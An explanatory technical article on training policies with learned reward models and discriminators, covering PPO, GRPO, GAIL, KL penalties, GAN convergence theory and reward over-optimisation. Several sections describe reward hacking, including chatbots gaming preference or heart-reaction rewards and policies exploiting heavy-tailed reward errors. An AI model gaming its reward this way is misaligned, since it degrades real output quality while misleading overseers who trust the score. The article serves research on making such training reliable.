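# Reinforcement Learning from Learned Reward Models and Discriminators: Where It Is Used and Why Training Becomes Unstable

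## How a learned reward trains a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns by trial and error. The model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. In chess or a video game, the reward comes from the rules, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In many other systems, it comes from a second model trained on data. A simulated robot learns to walk using rewards from a network that scores how closely its movements resemble an expert's. A chatbot learns to answer using rewards from a network that predicts which answers people prefer. Researchers have also used learned rewards to train models that write text, recommend products, aim cameras and accompany live musicians.

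Training a policy on a learned reward has a reputation for instability. Performance can swing up and down, collapse after a promising start, or end with a high score but poor output. It is hard to tell how much of this trouble comes from the learned reward and how much would occur with any reward.

### From reward to policy update

The model that acts is the policy. In a given state s (a robot's joint angles, say, or a prompt and the words written so far) it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each possible action a, such as a motor command or the next word, and samples one. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

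return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Policy-gradient methods approach it in small steps. The policy acts for a while, the algorithm compares how each action turned out with what the policy usually achieves from that state, and it then shifts the policy's parameters to make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The usual estimate of the direction to move in, as given by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is

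g = average over the batch of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of the action, and A is the advantage, or how much better the action did than expected. The reward enters the formula only through the value of A. The formula needs no derivative of the reward, so anything that produces a score can train a policy.

The estimate holds only near the policy that collected the data, and a large step on old data can ruin the policy. PPO, which Schulman and colleagues proposed, limits the step by clipping the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had probability 0.10 under the old policy, raising it beyond 0.12 does not increase the objective further. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random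 policy got 0 and the best result 1, the unclipped version averaged −0.39 and the clipped one 0.82. The unclipped average was negative because of a very low score on one task, "half cheetah". These tasks have hand-written rewards, so a learned reward did not cause the failure.

PPO estimates the advantage with the help of a value model, a second network that predicts the return. For a language model this network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to do without it. The policy writes several answers to one question, the reward model scores them, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's spread:

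A = (score − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.283. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes every word of the first answer more likely and every word of the last less likely, regardless of what each word contributed. The advantages would be the same if the scores were much closer together, at 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49.

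GRPO works equally well with a verifiable reward, which comes from a fixed check such as comparison with a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets this reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three have −0.58 each. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation favours questions whose answers vary little. But dropping the division reduces the weight of hard questions on which only a few attempts succeed, and those may be valuable.

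Most language-model training adds a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's output distribution moves from that of a reference model. For each sampled word the cost is

β × log( probability under the policy / probability under the reference model )

and its average over the policy's own samples is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If the policy gives a word probability 0.50 where the reference model gives 0.25, and β is 0.1, the word costs 0.07. PPO's clipping does a different job: it limits one update, while the KL penalty counts the distance covered since the reference point, with the aim of keeping the policy where the reward model is still reliable. Settings differ widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, and DeepSeek's later *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy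 every 400 steps, so that the reference point itself moved.

### Why designers learn the reward

The most obvious reason to learn a reward is that, for some tasks, nobody can write the goal as a formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. Simpler tasks do have formulas. The standard reward for a simulated walker, for example, adds points for staying up and moving forward and subtracts some for effort. But if a formula leaves something out, the agent may learn to score well without doing what was intended, which is called reward hacking. The survey cites agents that collected intermediate points without achieving the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

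People can often demonstrate or recognise behaviour they want but cannot define. A policy can learn from their demonstrations, although it is hard for the policy to outperform the demonstrator. It can also learn from people's judgements of behaviour, which they can give even if they cannot perform the task themselves.

A second reason is technical and applies even where there are plenty of good examples. In a generative adversarial network, the design from which many of these systems descend, a generator makes images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Pixels vary continuously, so the discriminator's derivative shows how to adjust each pixel. This doesn't work for text, because the policy chooses between separate words and can't change a word by a small amount. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) make the same point about chords in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training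 Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, noting that gradients cannot pass back through the sampling of a sequence. Robotics has a similar problem, because the effects of a robot's actions depend on a physical world whose equations the learner does not have. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems because it needs only the discriminator's score.

When a task has a fixed check, designers may prefer it to a learned reward. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using known answers and test cases to compute rewards for mathematics and code. It avoids learned rewards for these tasks because they had proved open to reward hacking in large-scale training and retraining them took substantial resources. For helpfulness and harmlessness, which can't be checked this way, DeepSeek used learned rewards.

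### Three ways to train a reward model

A discriminator learns to tell demonstrations from the policy's own output. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, labels the expert's state-action pairs 1 and the learner's 0 and trains a classifier on the mixture. If D is the probability that a sample is a demonstration, the binary cross-entropy loss is

loss = − average of log D over demonstrations − average of log(1 − D) over policy samples

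A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything has a loss of 1.39. One that gives demonstrations 0.9 and policy samples 0.1 has a loss of 0.21. (With unlimited data and capacity, D would depend only on how common a sample is in each of the two sources.)

The designer must still turn D into a reward. A common choice is −log(1 − D), which is 0.11 when D is 0.1, 0.69 when D is 0.5 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. It appears in *Exciting Action* (2024), on humanoid locomotion, and in the music system of Wu and colleagues. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) also uses it, though its formulas look different because it labels the policy's samples 1. Another choice is log D − log(1 − D), which is negative for samples that look more like the policy's than the expert's.

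A preference model learns from comparisons. A person sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the reward model's two scores into a probability of that choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, it predicts a preference for A with probability 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores together and eventually past each other. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing because the loss depends only on their difference, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. *DeepSeekMath* notes that GRPO suits such models because both work by comparing answers to the same question.

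The judge can be a language model instead of a person. To train its helpfulness reward model, *DeepSeek-R1* had an earlier language model compare each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and kept the 66,000 pairs on which the verdict was clear. A reward model trained this way predicts another model's approval, and so predicts human approval only indirectly.

The third kind is a classifier of outcomes or user reactions. Each example carries a label y of 1 or 0 for what happened: the solution was correct or not, the user reacted or did not. With p for the predicted probability, the loss that Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, give for a classifier of correct solutions is again cross-entropy:

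loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

The arithmetic matches the discriminator's. The labels do not, because here they record a result and not where the sample came from.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the team built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. A classifier trained on this set will overestimate how often replies receive hearts, but this does little harm as long as the score is only used to rank replies.

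Labels can also come from the task itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, study a policy that moves a small window across a cluttered image while a classifier tries to name the digit hidden there. The classifier's confidence in the right digit becomes the policy's reward:

reward = log(probability given to the right label) − log(probability of that label by chance)

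With ten equally likely digits, a classifier that has learned nothing gives the right one 0.1, and the reward is zero. At 0.8 the reward is 2.08. In skill discovery the same formula serves a different end. The policy receives a random skill label and moves through a set of rooms, and the classifier guesses the label from where it ends up. High reward means that different labels lead to recognisably different behaviour. (Li and colleagues call this classifier a discriminator, but no demonstrations are involved.)

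### Frozen and co-trained reward models

The other main design choice is whether the reward model goes on learning. A frozen reward model stops before the policy starts. In the recipe that the RLHF Book, the web edition of the textbook mentioned above, traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the loop runs like this:

1. Engineers train a language model to follow instructions. This model becomes the starting policy and often the reference model as well.
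2. They collect comparisons between answers, train the reward model on them and fix its parameters.
3. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
4. The reward model scores the answers, and the KL penalty is charged against them.
5. PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy, and the loop returns to step 3.

Step 5 has simpler variants. Han and colleagues, for example, sampled four answers to each prompt and trained the policy on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. In every variant, a given answer to a given prompt gets the same score throughout training.

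A co-trained reward model keeps learning from the policy's new output. Ho and Ermon's imitation method is the standard case:

1. The designer supplies a fixed set of expert trajectories and starts the policy and the discriminator from random parameters.
2. The policy acts in the simulator and produces fresh trajectories.
3. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling the fresh trajectories from the expert's.
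4. The policy takes one step towards behaviour that the updated discriminator rates as expert-like. Ho and Ermon used TRPO here, a forerunner of PPO that caps the KL divergence between successive policies.
5. The loop returns to step 2.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, updating each before the other has converged. Each discriminator update changes the reward function, so the same stride may earn 2.30 in one round and 0.69 a few rounds later. Li and colleagues use the same loop, except that their classifier learns from labelled trajectories that the policy has gathered.

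Designers can also choose how often to update the learned reward relative to the policy. Early in training, Wu and colleagues updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. *DeepSeekMath* alternated more slowly, keeping the reward model fixed for a whole round and then training it on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data. This is co-training by definition, though within a round it works like training against a frozen reward model.

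The settings where learned rewards are common differ on both choices.

| Setting | Input to the reward model | Training data | Frozen or co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot imitation | States and actions, or states alone | Expert trajectories against the policy's | Co-trained by Ho and Ermon |
| Attention and skill discovery | What the policy has looked at, or where it has gone | The true label of the image, or the skill label | Co-trained by Li and colleagues |
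| Text generation | A full or partial text | Human text against generated text | Usually co-trained |
| Dialogue | The conversation so far and a reply | Human replies against generated ones, or ratings | Either |
| Recommendation | A user's history and a suggested item | Logged clicks, purchases or sessions | Either |
| Chat assistants | A prompt or conversation and an answer | Preference pairs, safety labels, user reactions | Usually frozen, as with Han and colleagues |
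| Live music | Chords alone for the discriminator; melody and chords for the coherence models | Composed chords against the policy's; true melody–chord pairs against shuffled ones | Both kinds at once in the system of Wu and colleagues |

Training often uses several reward models at once. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and varied the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.3. The live-music system combines the discriminator's reward with scores for harmonic fit and penalties for silence and repetition. Only the discriminator's reward changes during training, while the other terms stay fixed.

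### What counts as instability

"Unstable" describes several different observations, and most of them require a measure of performance other than the reward that trains the policy. A separate measure is especially important with a co-trained discriminator, because the reward can fall as the policy improves. If imitation succeeds perfectly, D settles at 0.5 and the reward at 0.69 per step, which may be less than the policy received halfway through training against a weak discriminator. Ho and Ermon could judge their runs because each simulated task came with a true cost function, which they did not use to train the imitator.

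On such an outside measure, returns may oscillate, with the policy repeatedly improving and getting worse. They may also collapse. A policy that has performed well for thousands of updates can drop to the level of an untrained one within a few updates, and often stays there. A third sign appears only when researchers repeat the training with the same code and data but a different random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters and the sampling. One run may match the expert while another fails. Averaging the runs hides this variation, and a small number of runs gives a poor estimate of it. Schulman and colleagues ran three seeds per task, which was enough to rank algorithms across seven tasks but too few to show how often any one algorithm fails.

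In mode collapse, the policy narrows to a few responses that score well, so its output loses variety. A musician who tried an accompaniment model trained without a discriminator told Wu and colleagues that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords." The team measured variety with the Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of outputs contains.

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Han and colleagues found that putting too much weight on predicted heart reactions could produce a chatbot that repeatedly ended messages with "Bye! Sending Love!" Wary of the same effect, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of *DeepSeek-R1*'s final training stage.

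Oscillation and collapse are visible in a plot of returns, but returns can climb smoothly throughout training despite mode collapse or over-optimisation. When Wu and colleagues removed only the discriminator from their system, the chords still fitted the melody well but became less varied, which a plot of harmony alone would not have shown.

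## What theory proves about learned rewards

Oscillation and over-optimisation both appear in an imitation problem with one state and two actions, which is small enough to solve by hand. The discriminator makes no mistakes on its training data, so both failures come from how the policy and the reward interact.

### What a perfect discriminator rewards

Suppose the expert produces a sample with probability p, the policy produces it with probability q, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers from each. To minimise its cross-entropy loss, it should choose the D that maximises

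p log D + q log(1 − D)

The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero when

D* = p / (p + q)

This is the optimal discriminator that Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, use in their analysis of GANs. Since D*/(1 − D*) = p/q, its logit, which is one of the two common choices of reward, is a log density ratio:

log D* − log(1 − D*) = log p − log q

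A perfect discriminator rewards an action for being more common in the demonstrations than in the policy's behaviour, so the action's reward falls as the policy takes it more often.

In the example, the expert chooses action A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the policy starts with 0.2 and 0.8. The reward is log 4, or about 1.39, for A and −1.39 for B, a gap of log 16, or about 2.77. The table shows the rewards from a newly trained discriminator as the policy changes.

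| Policy's probability of A | D for A | D for B | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | +2.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.29 | +1.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −1.56 |

If the designer freezes the discriminator from the first row, the reward for A stays 2.77 higher than the reward for B, whatever the policy does. The average reward rises until the policy never chooses B, although the expert chooses B a fifth of the time. This is over-optimisation, and it happens even though the discriminator was exactly correct for the policy it was trained on.

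A co-trained discriminator corrects this error but can make the policy overshoot. If the policy reaches 0.95, the next discriminator gives B a higher reward, which moves the policy back toward 0.8. The size of the overshoot depends on the step size and on how recently the discriminator was updated. If the steps are small and the discriminator is updated after each one, the reward gap shrinks as the policy approaches 0.8, and the policy stops there. With GRPO, the policy would not slow down in this way, because the advantages do not depend on the size of the gap.

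In practice the discriminator also learns gradually, so its scores lag behind the policy. Suppose the discriminator has one adjustable logit per action, the policy has one parameter (the log-odds of A), and both learn continuously at the same rate. A linear approximation near the match then predicts that co-training oscillates but still converges, with each overshoot about a sixth as large as the one before.

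### Cycling

The swings do not always die out. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) proves this with a model called the Dirac-GAN. Its generator always outputs a single number, θ, and every real example is 0. The discriminator's logit for an input x is w × x, so the generator and discriminator have one parameter each.

Suppose θ starts above zero. The discriminator learns that positive numbers are fake and tilts its line downwards, which pushes θ towards 0. The slope is steepest just as θ arrives, so θ carries on to the other side. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats. With the standard GAN loss and very small steps, the motion near the target is

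rate of change of θ = w/2
rate of change of w = −θ/2

The eigenvalues of this system are ±i/2. The real part of an eigenvalue determines how fast a deviation from the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the real part is zero, so the two parameters circle the solution forever. Mescheder and colleagues also showed that θ² + w² stays constant at any distance from the solution, which rules out slow convergence.

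Because real training takes finite steps, updating both models simultaneously makes them spiral away from the solution. Near the solution, with a learning rate of 0.1, their distance from it grows by a factor of about 3.5 over a thousand steps. In experiments, alternating the updates produced stable cycles.

In the two-action example, the expert and the policy both choose both actions, so scoring them wrongly raises the discriminator's loss, which pulls D back to 0.5. The Dirac-GAN has no such correction once θ reaches 0, because all samples are then identical and the slope of the line doesn't affect the loss. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images behave similarly because they fill only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. They cite an earlier proof that training converges locally, under suitable assumptions, when both distributions have densities, meaning that they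 spread over the whole space.

These proofs concern generators that receive the discriminator's derivative, but a policy trained only on the score can cycle too. Suppose a policy samples a number x from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, and its reward is the logit w × x. The expected policy gradient for θ is w, so the policy again follows the slope of the line. Random sampling helps because it spreads out the policy's samples, so a wrong slope increases the discriminator's loss. Near the solution, the swings then shrink at a rate of σ²/8. Reducing σ from 0.5 to 0.1 makes them last 25 times as long, so a policy that becomes more deterministic during training loses some of this damping.

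A gradient penalty is a more direct cure. It charges the discriminator for having a steep slope, which in this model means adding (γ/2)w² to its loss. The eigenvalues become

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

Any positive γ makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative. At γ = 0.2 the parameters spiral inwards, and at γ = 1 the rotation stops. A stronger penalty can slow convergence. At γ = 2 one eigenvalue is −0.13, so the slowest part of the error takes longer to fade than at γ = 1, where both are −0.5.

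Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to general GANs, provided that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, training starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs also stabilised the Dirac-GAN. Training the discriminator faster than the generator did not stabilise it, and switching to the Wasserstein distance, a popular remedy, did not either with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) proves that a newer loss, RpGAN, circles in the same way and that a gradient penalty again restores local convergence.

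### Saturation

If the discriminator learns much faster than the policy, its scores can become useless. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that when real and generated data occupy separate regions, some discriminator classifies every sample correctly and is completely flat around each one. The same holds at almost every point if the two lie on thin surfaces that merely cross. The generator then receives zero gradient. If a trained discriminator differs from this ideal one by an error ε, the generator's gradient is at most a constant times ε/(1 − ε), which shrinks to zero as the error does.

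"Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks" (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) tests its theory on an image generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data. Each time, Arjovsky and Bottou fixed the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even when the images looked good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude. Training the generator to minimize −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real, avoids the vanishing gradient. But the paper proves that these updates have infinite variance under a simple model of the discriminator's errors.

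The theorems do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because the policy update does not use the discriminator's derivative. A saturated discriminator can still give every policy sample nearly the same reward. If two samples have D values of 0.001 and 0.002, their rewards under −log(1 − D) differ by only 0.001, while their logits differ by 0.69. But once a discriminator separates the two sources, its training loss barely depends on how it ranks the bad samples, so a policy rewarded with logits, or with scores rescaled by GRPO, may follow noise.

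Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy was to add noise to both the real and generated samples until they overlap. The discriminator can then no longer separate them perfectly, and its gradient moves generated samples towards nearby real ones.

### Exact imitation and the entropy bonus

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's imitation method, includes an entropy bonus, which pays the policy for acting unpredictably so that it keeps exploring. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, asked whether training can come to rest at exact imitation when the bonus is present. They treated D and the policy as free values for each state and action and let the learning rate shrink towards zero. Their equations make D the probability that a sample came from the policy. With D as the probability of a demonstration, the equations are

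rate of change of D = ρ_E π_E / D − ρ π / (1 − D)
rate of change of π = ρ × A

Here π_E and π are the probabilities that the expert and the policy give to the action, and ρ_E and ρ measure how often each visits the state. A is the advantage under the reward −log(1 − D) − λ log π, where λ sets the size of the entropy bonus.

At exact imitation, D is 0.5 everywhere and the first equation gives zero. The discriminator's reward is 0.69 for every action, so it doesn't push the policy towards any of them. But the entropy bonus is larger for rarer actions. In the two-action example, it is 0.22λ for A and 1.61λ for B, so the policy drifts away from the expert towards B. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL can't converge to exact imitation in general, and that setting λ to zero removes this obstacle.

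Their theorem does not show that GAIL oscillates. With a fresh discriminator after every small step, the two-action policy settles where the imitation reward and the entropy bonus balance. The expert chooses A with probability 0.80, while the policy ends up choosing it with probability 0.76 for λ = 0.1 and 0.61 for λ = 1. The entropy bonus causes this gap, but the swings in real training curves need some other explanation.

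To study stability, the team cut each trajectory to a single step. The equations for one action then involve only that action. Writing c for the probability of the state, E for the expert's probability of the action and y for the policy's, they are

rate of change of D = cE/D − cy/(1 − D)
rate of change of y = −c log(1 − D) − cλ log y − cλ

These equations do not keep the action probabilities summing to one. When λ is zero and imitation is exact, the second equation raises the probability of every action at a rate of 0.69c, so with two actions the total grows at 1.39c. The one-step equations therefore move away from exact imitation even without an entropy bonus, which contradicts the result for full trajectories.

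Subtracting the average change across actions restores the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The constant terms cancel, and at exact imitation the probability of A falls at a rate of 0.69cλ while the probability of B rises at the same rate. The entropy bonus therefore does cause some of the drift, and the rest came from the missing constraint.

Luo and colleagues then added a controller, a correction from control theory, to both equations. In the discriminator's equation, it is −k(D − 0.5), which pulls D towards 0.5. In the policy's equation, it cancels the drift at exact imitation and adds a term of strength α. They proved that, for suitable k and α, the one-step system returns to exact imitation after a small disturbance.

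Their proof treats each action separately, which normalised probabilities do not allow, but the conclusion still holds. Near exact imitation, when the squared errors in D and y are summed over all actions, the terms that link D to y cancel, and the sum shrinks whenever k is positive and α is less than cλ. A similar argument shows that one-step GAIL with no entropy bonus and no controller settles at exact imitation if it starts nearby and the expert takes each action with nonzero probability. Persistent oscillation must therefore come from what the one-step model omits, such as long trajectories, large updates and behaviour that the expert never shows.

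The policy's half of the controller requires the expert's action probabilities, which are what the policy is trying to learn. The practical method, C-GAIL, therefore keeps only the discriminator's half, as a penalty of (k/2)(D − 0.5)². Luo and colleagues say this version has no convergence guarantee, even for one step. The penalty should damp the swings, but it is zero at D = 0.5, so it does not remove the drift. With k = 1, it also weakens the discriminator's response by a fifth when the policy nearly matches the expert, which gives the entropy bonus slightly more influence.

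The experimental results are consistent with that. The team added the penalty to GAIL-DAC, a variant of GAIL that reuses old samples, and tested it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control. With four demonstrations and five random seeds per task, the penalty reduced the range of oscillation by a factor of about ten on the simulated "ant" and more than three on the walker. By the end of training, the distance between the states the policy visited and those the expert visited was less than half what it was without the penalty on all five tasks.

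The penalty also helped the original GAIL. On the ant task, it raised the average return from 2,087 to 2,411, compared with the expert's 2,408, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21. Values of k from 0.1 to 10 all worked. Results on Atari games were less consistent. Over ten runs, the average score on *Q\*bert* rose from −7 to 429, but on *Seaquest* it fell from 1,474 to 1,389.

Other researchers have proved that GAIL converges under stronger assumptions, as Luo and colleagues summarise. Chen and colleagues (2020) proved convergence to a stationary point, where the updates stop but the policy need not match the expert. Proofs of convergence to the expert assume either independent samples and dynamics that are linear in known features, or a strongly concave objective, which has a single well-defined peak. These results are consistent with the drift caused by the entropy bonus, because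 they concern different objectives or more restricted environments. They also don't cover a robot with contact forces and a deep network for a discriminator.

### Where a frozen reward leads

With a frozen reward model and a KL penalty, the best policy has a simple formula. Let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y and r(y) the answer's score. Training maximises the sum over answers of

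π(y) r(y) − β π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

A small increase in π(y) changes this total at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. At the optimum the rate must be the same for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would help. So log(π/π₀) equals r/β plus a constant, and

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp( r(y)/β )

The objective has only this one maximum, so it does not cause the policy to cycle. The risk is that the policy at that maximum is the wrong one.

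Suppose the reference model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.999 and an exploit that fools the reward model with probability 0.001. The reward model gives the ordinary answer a score of 1 and the exploit a score of 5. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the odds of the exploit by e⁴, or about 55, so the exploit makes up about 5% of outputs. At β = 0.5, the factor is e⁸, or about 2,981, and the exploit makes up about 75%. If people value the ordinary answer at 1 and the exploit at 0, the average score at β = 0.5 has risen to about 4.0, while the average true value has fallen to about 0.25.

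Halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. The formula describes the policy at the end of training, not how the policy changes along the way. Training will soon find an exploit that the policy samples once in a thousand answers, but it might never find one with a probability of one in a trillion.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

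*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty protects against reward-model errors depends on how common extreme errors are. The paper treats the reward model's score as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. The construction takes the answers that score above a threshold t and raises their total probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average score. Suppose the reference model's probability of scoring above t is exp(−√t), which is heavy-tailed. The KL divergence is then 0.26 at t = 1,000, 0.031 at t = 100,000, and 0.010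 at t = 1,000,000. With a light tail of exp(−t), the KL divergence would stay near 10 however high the threshold. When the extreme scores come from error and the true value is light-tailed, such a policy gains almost no true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also proved that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without bound. This happens because the factor exp(score/β) in the formula for the optimal policy splits into exp(value/β) × exp(error/β), so the policy favours high value regardless of how it treats error.

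The team examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. It was less clear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were light-tailed. A search for strings with exceptionally high scores found none that a policy could exploit with little KL divergence. Using the best string for 1% of outputs would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

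But experiments have found over-optimisation in reward models like these. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption fails, because features that wrongly raise the reward may also make answers worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked. Bounding the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. If true value is itself heavy-tailed, however, as with trading profits, a bound obscures important differences between extreme outcomes.

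A perfect discriminator avoids the problem even without a bound on the reward. On samples from the policy the discriminator was trained against, the ratio p/q averages at most 1, so the log ratio exceeds t with probability at most e^−t.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The order-2 version is the log of the average of π/π₀ over the policy's samples, so it rises sharply when the policy makes rare answers many times more likely. In the example with tail exp(−√t), it rises from 22 at t = 1,000 to 298 at t = 100,000, while the KL divergence falls. They proved that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a family of heavy-tailed distributions that includes this example but not power laws, which have even heavier tails. In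 their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept the learned score closer to a trusted reference score than a KL penalty did.

### Rewards that can't be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a flawed reward cannot do harm. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy is unhackable, increasing its expected return can never reduce the true return.

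Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a given room or never clean it. It becomes hackable if the robot may choose at random, because it then ranks cleaning only the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, above always cleaning only the kitchen, which earns nothing from the proxy and is worth 1.

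Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set of possible policies includes a small region in which every action probability can vary freely, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. The expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, or one reward gives every policy the same return, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, which makes the proxy hackable. The result still holds when only policies that do well on the proxy are considered.

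An earlier theorem established that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem's conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which measure how often each policy takes each action in each state, not all lie on one line. It also extends the negative result to learned models of the environment, which include simulated users. If such a model ranks policies differently from reality, there will almost always be two policies that it ranks in the wrong order, and even a finite list of policies offers no general guarantee.

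Neural network policies can vary their action probabilities, so the negative theorem suggests that almost any learned reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because a reward counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training never moves from the better policy to the worse one. Their definition also doesn't distinguish between giving a good policy a low score and giving a bad policy a high one, although the first error is much less worrying.

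*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

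Even a high correlation between a learned reward and true value doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. Suppose a base model gives poor answers 40% of the time, good answers 59.9% of the time and exploits 0.1% of the time. Poor answers score 0, good answers 1 and exploits 5, but the exploits have a true value of 0, while the other scores match true value. Because exploits are so rare, score and true value correlate at 0.95. Yet the policy with the highest score produces only exploits, so average true value drops from 0.6 to 0.

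### What the proofs leave out

The assumption that D and π can take any value for each state and action does not hold for neural networks. An update that corrects the discriminator's score for one stride also changes its scores for similar strides, and an update to the policy in one state also changes its behavior in similar states. Most of the convergence proofs also assume very small steps and a start near the solution, but in practice policies and discriminators usually start far from it.

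Finite samples can cause errors even in the two-action example. The expert chooses B a fifth of the time, so there is an 11% chance that ten demonstrations never include it. When that happens, a perfect discriminator for the data gives B a D of zero, and the policy learns to avoid B. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) begins to deal with such errors for language models. Its bounds have separate terms for the limited number of prompts and sampled answers, for errors in the reward model, and for clipping the KL estimate, which is common practice. The reward model errors include those that grow as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

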